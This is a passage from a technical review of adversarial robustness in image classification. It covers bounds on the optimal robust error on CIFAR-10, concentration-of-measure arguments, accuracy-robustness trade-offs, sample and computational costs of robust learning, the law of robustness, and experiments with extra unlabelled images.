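The 26% upper bound on CIFAR-10's optimal robust error comes from one network, and a more robust network would lower it. A lower bound has to hold for every possible classifier, so it can depend only on the data distribution and the threat model. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, note that the optimal robust error is never below the lowest possible error on clean data, since the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. Any optimal robust error above that level comes from inputs of different classes that lie close together.

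### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by no more than 2ε. An attacker who can change each picture by up to ε can then turn both into the same halfway picture. The classifier must give that picture one label, so under attack it gets at most one of the two right.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used this fact to compute the optimal robust error. They paired off as many images as possible, each with an image of the other class no more than 2ε away, using no image twice. Any classifier makes at least one error per pair. They proved that, with two classes, some classifier makes exactly as many errors as there are pairs.

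Three cats are on a line at 0, 3.5 and 4, and three dogs are at 5, 9 and 10, with ε = 1. The dog at 5 is within 2ε = 2 of the cats at 3.5 and 4, but it can pair with only one of them. No other dog is close enough to a cat to pair, so the six animals form only one pair and the optimal robust error is one in six. A classifier that answers "cat" below 6.5 and "dog" above it achieves this error, misclassifying only the dog at 5.

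For continuous distributions, the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, in which one class's distribution is moved onto the other's so that as little probability mass as possible moves farther than 2ε. If the two classes are equally common and D is the smallest fraction of mass that must move farther than 2ε, the optimal robust error is (1 − D)/2.

Suppose each example is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −2 for class A and +2 for class B, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The natural classifier puts its threshold at 0. An attacker with ε = 1 can make the classifier get any A example above −1 and any B example below +1 wrong. These make up 15.9% of each class, so the optimal robust error is at most 15.9%.

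No classifier can do better. We can show this by matching A examples with B examples exactly 2 to their right. Sliding curve A to the right by 2 centres it on 0, where it shares 31.7% of its area with curve B, so 31.7% of each class can be paired this way. The attacker can make the two examples in a pair indistinguishable, so any classifier must misclassify at least one of them. Its error rate under attack is therefore at least half of 31.7%, or 15.9%.

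| ε | Threshold at 0, robust error | Optimal robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% |

Once ε reaches 2, half the distance between the centres, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, and no classifier does better than one that always gives the same answer. Pydi and Jog point out that a small change in ε can therefore change the best classifier abruptly.

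With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images an attacker can make identical is not always enough to calculate the lowest possible error. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, give the example of three equally likely images from three classes. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, every classifier has an error of at least two thirds. If the attacker can do this to any two of them but not to all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes gets each image right half the time, while a deterministic one can still guarantee the right answer for only one of the three. The exact calculation therefore has to track larger groups of overlapping images as well as pairs, which takes too much computation for large datasets with ten classes.

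### Bounds computed from image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the optimal robust error was zero at almost every radius they tried. On CIFAR-10 it rose above zero only past a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. At a radius of 0.5 it must be 50%, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Pydi and Jog found similar results for cats and dogs (classes 3 and 5), with an optimal error of zero up to 40/255.

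Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to all ten classes and the full training set. They could not compute the exact optimum, but they computed upper and lower bounds on it that nearly coincide at small radii. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was zero at ℓ2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0. The result at 2.0 also holds for the usual ℓ∞ limit, because an ℓ2 ball of that radius contains every perturbation the limit allows. The best certified networks of the time had errors of 0.6 at radius 1.0 and 0.8 at radius 2.0. This comparison puts the networks at a slight disadvantage, because they were certified on images outside the training set.

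A smaller experiment avoids this unfairness. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES on 3,000 pictures of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the optimal error was close to zero, the network's error under attack stayed around 0.6, hardly better than the 0.67 of random guessing. They attribute this to a failure to fit the training data, which rules out overlapping classes and a shortage of examples and leaves the network or the training procedure as the cause. Larger networks helped slightly at small radii and not at all at larger ones.

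The distance between classes does not predict which dataset is harder. Bhagoji and colleagues found that reducing the best possible classifier to guessing takes a much larger ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart. Yet adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST.

These bounds are on the error rate, whereas networks train on a smooth loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the corresponding minimum for cross-entropy, again over all classifiers. The classifier that minimises cross-entropy can differ from the one that minimises errors. In the example with six animals, giving up the dog at 5 completely would make its cross-entropy infinite. The best compromise gives "cat" a probability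 of two thirds wherever that dog's range overlaps a cat's, for an average loss of 0.32. If a network's training loss under attack stays far above such a minimum, overlap between classes cannot explain the gap.

All the zeros above describe a finite set of pictures. Pydi and Jog thought it unreasonable to expect a zero for the true distribution at large radii, so they also treated each image as the centre of a cloud of Gaussian noise. For cats and dogs, this gave a lower bound of 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 3. But they set the noise's standard deviation to half the average distance between images of the two classes. By the formula for two Gaussians, the 25% bound implies a standard deviation of about 9 for each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody could recognise a photograph under so much noise, so the bound has little bearing on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

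### Concentration of measure

A second family of arguments starts from geometry. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that takes up a fair share of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors form such a set, an attacker can turn almost any input into an error with a small change.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied how robust a classifier with a given error rate can be, using two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, its errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap, centred on a pole. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly all the points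 lie near the equator. The cap's edge is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a distance of about 0.10. A typical correctly classified point is therefore about 0.10 from an error, and 99% of points are within 0.21. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, and even the other class is 0.3 away.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to a broad class of concentrated spaces, including the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the changed input itself, so a perfect classifier is immune by definition.

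These two results do not determine the optimal robust error. They convert a given clean error into a robust error, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out, so they do not limit the robustness of a classifier with no clean errors. On the two spheres, one such classifier compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) do cover perfect classifiers, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Inputs lie in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, as images do. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 means an even spread over the whole cube, and suppose the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

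1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. Two random points in a unit cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison.

The limit on robustness depends on U, and photographs are not spread evenly over the cube, where almost every point is coloured static. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the cube real classes occupy. For each class of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed its volume. At 32 by 32 pixels, the box for the average class of seeds had a volume of about exp(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. If the class lies inside its box, U is at least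 10¹⁰⁶⁷.

With a U that large, the formula gives a negative probability until ε reaches about 28. An attacker can turn any image of this size uniform grey with a smaller change than that. At higher resolutions, the classes shrink further relative to the cube. For the seeds, the 0.80 in the exponent rises to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels.

The measurement is rough. The original seed collection has 300 images per class, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged it with flips, crops and other alterations, so a real class may well extend outside its box. But only an astronomically large error would matter. U would have to be below about 150,000 for the bound to be non-trivial at an ℓ2 length of 1.74, the most that the usual CIFAR-10 attack can produce.

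In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) avoid the assumption about volume. They suppose that a smooth function generates images from a list of random Gaussian numbers, and they apply the concentration argument to those numbers. Every classifier is then vulnerable even if the images occupy a tiny fraction of the cube. The result depends instead on the assumption that the generator is smooth. A smooth generator can pass gradually from any image to any other, so it also produces pictures halfway between a cat and a truck, which may not exist among real photographs.

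If they do, robustness could be achievable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. The boxes are evidence for the first condition but not the second.

### Accuracy against robustness

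Even where a robust classifier exists, it may have to give up some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time, but their average does 99.9% of the time.

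An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, barely affects the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from η times the label to −η times the label. Together, the weak features then point to the wrong class.

Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features look like class −1. It can arise in two ways: as an attacked example of class +1, or as an untouched example of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. No classifier can tell which it is. If it answers +1, it is right about the attacked example and wrong about the natural one. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked +1 examples and the second only 5% of natural −1 examples, a ratio of 19 to 1. So each percentage point of clean error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. (When the strong feature is wrong on the attacked example too, the ratio is 1 to 19, which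 only makes matters worse.) If p is the reliability of the strong feature,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%.

The optimal robust error on this task is low, at 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attacker. No classifier can do better under attack, because robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, and this limit meets the earlier one at exactly 95%. Achieving this robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

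Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes and found that its loss of clean accuracy depends on whether the attacker's norm matches the shape of the noise in the data. If it does, the same classifier is optimal at every attack radius, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can erase every feature whose class means differ from the midpoint by less than ε. The best robust classifier ignores those features, although they are useful on clean data. In published CIFAR-10 models, the loss of clean accuracy also depends on the norm.

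Uneven class sizes also produce a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for the best ordinary and the best robust classifier of two Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 limit. For the two bell curves from before, with ε = 1 and only one example in ten from class B, the best ordinary threshold is 0.55 and the best robust threshold is 1.10. Switching from the ordinary threshold to the robust one raises clean error from 1.2% to 1.9% and lowers robust error from 8.7% to 7.0%.

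### What separated classes prove

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied to the trade-off argument by measuring how far apart images with different labels are in real datasets. At the usual attack radius ε, an attacker can confuse two images only if they are within 2ε of each other, or about 0.063 in the ℓ∞ norm. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, and the closest test image to a training image of another class was 0.220 away. The smallest separation among their datasets was in SVHN, photographs of house numbers, where the closest training images with different labels were 0.094 apart, still more than 0.063.

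A classifier that returns the label of the known image nearest to its input is therefore both accurate and robust on those samples. If images of different classes are always at least 0.212 apart, an input within 0.106 of a known cat is no nearer to any image of another class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seen in practice must come from the way networks learn, since it is not inherent in these datasets.

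The conclusion holds for the images they measured but does not follow for the distribution those images came from, because the classifier they describe uses the correct label of every image it is tested on. The distribution may also include pairs of images that an attacker could make a classifier confuse, even if no such pair appears in a collection of 60,000.

In Tsipras's example, no classifier can have a robust error below 5% on new examples, but a sample can misleadingly suggest otherwise. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features, as above, any two examples differ by random amounts on every weak feature, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of those differences. Even the closest two examples of opposite classes will therefore be about 4 apart, more than thirty times the 0.12 at which an attacker could confuse them. The sample easily passes the separation test,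 and a nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on it under attack.

Very small shifts in a distribution can also change the optimal robust error. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a sequence of three-class problems that approach a final one. The optimal robust error is one third for every problem in the sequence and two thirds for the final one. In each earlier problem, the third class is slightly too far from the other two for an adversary to make them overlap, but in the final problem the adversary can move all three classes to a single point. An almost perfect estimate of the distribution can therefore still give the wrong optimal error.

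According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), some distributions have a positive lower bound on the error an attacker adds, even if the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly. Where the likelier label changes back and forth over a short range of inputs, a classifier that ignores the changes makes errors even without an attack, and one that follows them has boundaries close to many inputs, so small perturbations can change its output. But this result covers only the least favourable members of a large family of distributions, and nobody has shown that the distribution of photographs is one of them.

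For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lower bound on unavoidable error from the data is therefore still zero. A pair of images with different correct labels whose pixels all differ by at most 16/255 would be the first sign of unavoidable error, though it would take many such pairs to raise the bound by a percentage point. Another source of evidence is whether people would still give the original label to the images on which the best networks fail.

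## The theoretical cost of learning a robust classifier

A highly robust classifier for CIFAR-10 may well exist, since nobody has found any overlap between the dataset's classes at 8/255. But it has to be learned with limited images, network size and computation. Theorists have worked out how much harder each of these limits can make learning, mostly in simplified settings.

### How many examples robustness needs

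In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD training on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their network classified nearly all of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of test images without an attack. The network was evidently large enough to fit the attacked training images, and the training worked, so they suspected a shortage of data. They then devised a task simple enough to prove how severe such a shortage can be.

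Each input in the task is a list of d numbers. Each number has a mean of about +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but the learner does not know which class has which mean. Noise with a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4) obscures this pattern. The ideal linear classifier uses the true pattern of +1s and −1s as its weights.

With d = 10,000 and noise of 5, the ideal classifier gives the correct class an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 500. An attacker who can change each number in the input by 0.5 can lower the score by 5,000, which leaves the average ten standard deviations above zero. The optimal robust error is therefore practically zero.

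A learner with one training example can use that example as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels on a new clean input, so the error rate is below 0.01%. An attacker prevents this cancellation by moving every number in the input against the sign of its weight. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights, which limits the attacker's effect.

| Examples averaged | Average clean score | Reduction by the attack | Standard deviation | Robust error |
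|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 1,220 | about 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 940 | about 0.4% |

If the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4) as the number of dimensions d increases, one example is still enough for clean accuracy. But the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, so for a fixed ε, a hundred times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples.

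Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of each mean is close to zero. If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimates from inputs of one class and add them to inputs of the other. To a learner with only the training data, the two classes then appear to have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier does better than chance. The attacker does not need to see the classifier, and the same change works on every input of a class. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, note that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the √d gap to other norms.

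However, the number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all exactly +1 or −1, with each number only slightly more likely to match its class's pattern than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too.

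MNIST's digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer to the front of a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that MNIST is easier partly because rounding works on it, though it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Gaussian task. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did, as the Gaussian task would suggest.

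The extra examples need not all have labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES splits its loss. Stability depends only on whether the classifier's answer changes under attack, so a learner can improve it using unlabelled images. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier can be almost as easy as learning an ordinary one. They also used unlabelled images to improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

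### When robust training fails

The Gaussian result concerns a single family of distributions. Learning theorists usually ask how many examples suffice whatever the distribution is, and the answer depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning two labels to them, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension of a class, v, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning can reach an error rate of η with a number of examples proportional to v/η, simply by picking any classifier in the class that fits the examples.

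Adversarial training, the robust version of that method, searches a class, such as all the weight settings of one architecture, for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on attacked training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this can fail even when the VC dimension is 1, the search always finds the best classifier on the training examples, and the class contains a classifier that makes no errors under attack.

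A small version of their construction has 300 possible inputs, all of them cats, and an attacker can never turn two of them into the same altered input. Every classifier in the class answers "cat" except at 100 weak points, each of which the attacker can reach from a different input. There is one such classifier for each choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak point. If only 200 of the inputs ever occur, one classifier has no weak points near any of them.

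The learner sees 100 examples and discards every classifier with a weak point near one of them. Each remaining classifier has 100 weak points near inputs the learner hasn't seen, and at least half of those unseen inputs can occur in the test. The learner can't tell which ones, so the classifier it chooses will on average be vulnerable on at least 50 of the 200 inputs, a robust error of 25% or more, even though its clean error is zero. Larger versions of this construction make larger samples insufficient too, and Montasser and colleagues combined them into a single class for which no number of examples is enough.

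A learner can avoid this problem by outputting a classifier outside the class, such as the majority vote of any three different classifiers in it. An altered input can fool only one of the three, so the majority is always right. Montasser and colleagues proved that some learner of this kind succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension v. But their guarantee sometimes required a number of examples exponential in v, which left open whether robust learning inherently needs that many.

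### Why robustness need not cost more examples

Two papers from 2026 settled how many examples robust learning needs. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. To get within η of the lowest robust error in the class, a number of examples proportional to v/η is enough if some classifier in the class has no robust errors, and a number proportional to v/η² is enough otherwise.

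Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently obtained the same rate slightly earlier for classes that contain a perfect robust classifier. His bound for other classes is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method robustly trains a classifier on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and lets the classifiers vote. To assess how the vote performs on new data, they leave out each example in turn, count only the votes of classifiers that weren't trained on it, and check whether any allowed change to the example makes the vote wrong. When a perfect robust classifier exists, the proof uses a counting argument to bound q, the number of examples on which this vote fails.

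1. For each failure, pick one altered version of the example that fools the vote. At least half of the classifiers that never saw the example get this version wrong. Those classifiers make up half of the total, so at least a quarter of all classifiers get it wrong.
2. An average classifier therefore gets at least q/4 of the chosen versions wrong. Since no classifier can get more than q wrong, at least one classifier in sixteen gets q/5 or more wrong.
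3. A classifier that trained robustly on an example is right on every allowed version of it. So a classifier can make a particular set of q/5 or more errors only if all of those examples came up tails, which happens in at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the outcomes.
4. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different sets of errors on q inputs (for q ≥ v), where e is about 2.718. This is far fewer than the 2^q sets that are conceivable.

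Together, these steps require

1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v × 2^(−q/5)

For v = 1 and q = 60, the right-hand side is 163/4,096, or about 0.04, which is too small. In general, q can't exceed 60v. A new example is statistically like one the learner left out, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60v/m. With a VC dimension of v = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%.

The proof uses only one altered version of each example, so the number of changes available to the attacker doesn't matter. It also shows that voting makes the attack harder, because the attacker must find a single change that fools half of the classifiers instead of a weak point in just one.

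This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d, so the worst distribution requires a number of examples proportional to d even without an attacker. The Gaussian task is unusually easy, and one example is enough to learn it without an attacker. Robustness raises the requirement to about √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. The theorem shows that the worst case for robust learning is no worse than the worst case for ordinary learning, but on a particular dataset robust learning can still require many more examples than ordinary learning.

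The theorem's guarantee is also relative to the best classifier in the class, which may itself be bad. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks gave every digit the same label under PGD training. If no network of that size can do better, a learner that matches the best of them meets the guarantee but is still useless. The theorem covers only the robust error due to limited data, not the optimal robust error or the additional error due to the limits of the model class.

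These numbers are also of little use for judging today's image classifiers. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 60v/m falls below 100% only if v is under about 830. But a network that can fit any two-way labelling of those images has, by definition, a VC dimension of at least 50,000. Whether CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training, as Schmidt suspected, therefore remains an open question.

### Model size and the law of robustness

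How far a model class falls short depends partly on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) connected that number to a function's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness, so some certified networks limit it.

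Their law of robustness says that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have

Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(nd/p)

The full formula also contains logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits the examples. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but keeping the Lipschitz constant small as n and d grow takes about n × d. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so n × d is about 154 million. By this formula, a smooth fit with a hundredth as many parameters would have a Lipschitz constant about ten times as large.

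The law assumes isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure that makes any slowly changing function nearly constant over almost all of the data. Suppose that each label is +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. A function with Lipschitz constant L takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n random labels, it has to take that rare value on a large share of the examples, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent very roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

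This argument only works if the labels contain noise, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine the label, and if the function's training error is below the noise level. Without noise, a simple smooth function might fit the data perfectly, so there would be no lower limit on size. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the limit also doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bartoldson's record-setting network was trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. With 200 million images, n × d exceeds 600 billion, far more than the network's number of parameters. This is consistent with the law, because a network can be robust without memorising the noise in its training set.

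The law is close to the best possible. A function can meet it by storing every training image with its label and placing a smooth bump around each image, which takes n × (d + 1) numbers. So 154 million is roughly the number of values in the CIFAR-10 training set.

However, images don't fill all of their 3,072 dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with a smaller "effective" dimension. They call their application to real data highly speculative. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which predicts one to ten million parameters. In Mądry's experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around three million.

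For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had at most about a billion, and they suggest that those networks may have been too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying that by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. For CIFAR-10, an effective dimension of 40 would reduce the count from 154 million to 2 million. Until someone measures this dimension reliably, we can't use the law to tell whether robust image classifiers are too small.

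The factor of d comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang proved laws for any distribution on a bounded region. Under one of them, a smooth fit requires only about n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Under another, which holds for functions of any size, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is 1.004, so this law barely constrains the Lipschitz constant.

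*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the isoperimetry assumption less drastically and keeps the factor of d. The law still holds if the concentration is weaker, if the data are a mixture of groups with different degrees of concentration, or if successive examples depend on one another. The paper also describes a 2026 result that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a classifier's average distance to its decision boundary. In that result, keeping the boundary at a constant distance requires p, the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, to be about n√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. The required size therefore depends heavily on the measure of robustness.

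Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites an analysis of two simplified kinds of network, one of which becomes robust once p reaches about n × d, while the other stays fragile at any size.

All of these laws apply to functions that fit their training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards solving it. Suppose noise keeps the average squared error on new data at 0.25 or above, but a function has an error of 0.16 on its training data. If the function is smooth enough that an attack can change its output by at most 0.05, its training error under attack is at most (√0.16 + 0.05)², or about 0.20. Its test error under attack is at least 0.25. Fitting noise smoothly therefore makes a function look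 more robust on the training set than it is on new data.

More and colleagues used this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The general form of the bound again grows only as n^(1/d). A refined form, for functions with small loss, also depends on the attack radius. Neither form includes the number of parameters, so nobody has yet derived from the law how large a network must be to reach a given robust accuracy.

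A theorem about language models brings data and model size together, although its attacker is of a different kind. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, analysed a simplified one-layer model that learns linear relationships in this way. Their attacker shifts the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ and leaves the individual inputs alone. They bound the worst-case error by

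ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where m is the width of the model's attention heads (its measure of size), N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. The distance the model can safely tolerate grows with √m. They also conclude that the number of extra examples needed to maintain performance grows with ρ², so an attacker with twice the reach makes the model need four times as many extra examples.

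The bound on its own doesn't establish this square law, because keeping its third term constant would require N to grow as ρ⁴, and adding examples doesn't change the second term. Simulations give firmer support for the dependence on size. With m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated distance grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted m^0.5. It is unknown whether either relationship applies to attacks on single inputs.

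### Computation

Even when there are enough examples to identify a robust classifier, finding it may take too long. For example, suppose each input is a long string of bits whose first bit gives the label. The remaining bits contain the same label, encrypted with a secret 128-bit key and fresh randomness for each input, and protected by an error-correcting code that can repair a few flipped bits. The attacker may flip a few bits anywhere in the input.

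A classifier that reads the first bit is easy to learn and perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but the attacker can fool it every time. One that knows the key can repair the flipped bits, decrypt the label and answer correctly under every attack, so a small, fast classifier achieves the optimal robust error of zero. About 150 training examples almost certainly determine the key, since each rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. But there are 2^128 possible keys, about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to try. If the encryption is secure, no feasible method can produce a classifier that does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

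*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved the hardness result that Zhao cites, which applies to algorithms that learn from estimated averages over the data. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) built hard tasks from cryptographic assumptions. It also proved a converse, that any task where computational limits alone prevent robustness would provide a basis for cryptography. Both papers' constructions prove that such tasks can exist, but the robust information in them is hidden by design, and nobody has shown that it is similarly hidden in photographs.

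Voting takes extra computation, even if the learner has a perfect robust trainer, meaning a procedure that always finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors under attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri's full vote involves 2^m training runs, though a random selection of them is enough. Montasser proved that the number of runs must, in general, grow with the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. For linear classifiers it is about as large as v, but for some classes it reaches 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when v is 10.

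On the hard classes in Montasser's proof, a learner that calls the robust trainer fewer than this number of times can have at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, no matter how many examples it has. With so few classifiers, there is always a pair of inputs that need opposite labels, but each classifier gives both the same label, so no combination of the classifiers can tell them apart. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three training runs is enough to achieve the best possible rate.

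Montasser's method needs a number of runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, all of which can happen in parallel. The method it replaces needed about n^v runs. For neural networks, though, PGD only approximates the perfect trainer that these theorems assume. Having several networks vote also multiplies the already heavy computation of adversarial training by the number of networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues.

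## What controlled training experiments show

Theorists have not settled whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for robust training. Researchers can test this more directly by changing one part of training and keeping the rest fixed. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Many use one of two wide residual networks, WRN-28-10 or the much larger WRN-70-16, where the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

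### Extra photographs

The makers of CIFAR-10 picked its pictures from a collection of 80 million tiny images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, went back to that collection for 500,000 more. They used a classifier to find 50,000 likely examples of each class and removed any image close to one in the test set. The new images had no reliable labels, so they trained in three stages:

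1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use it to label the new images.
3. Train a second network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The second network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. They attribute the seven-point gain in robustness to the extra images. With 100,000 extra images, the gain was about half as large. When they used the same 500,000 images for ordinary training, the network classified 96.4% of clean images correctly but none under attack, so extra data did not produce robustness without adversarial training.

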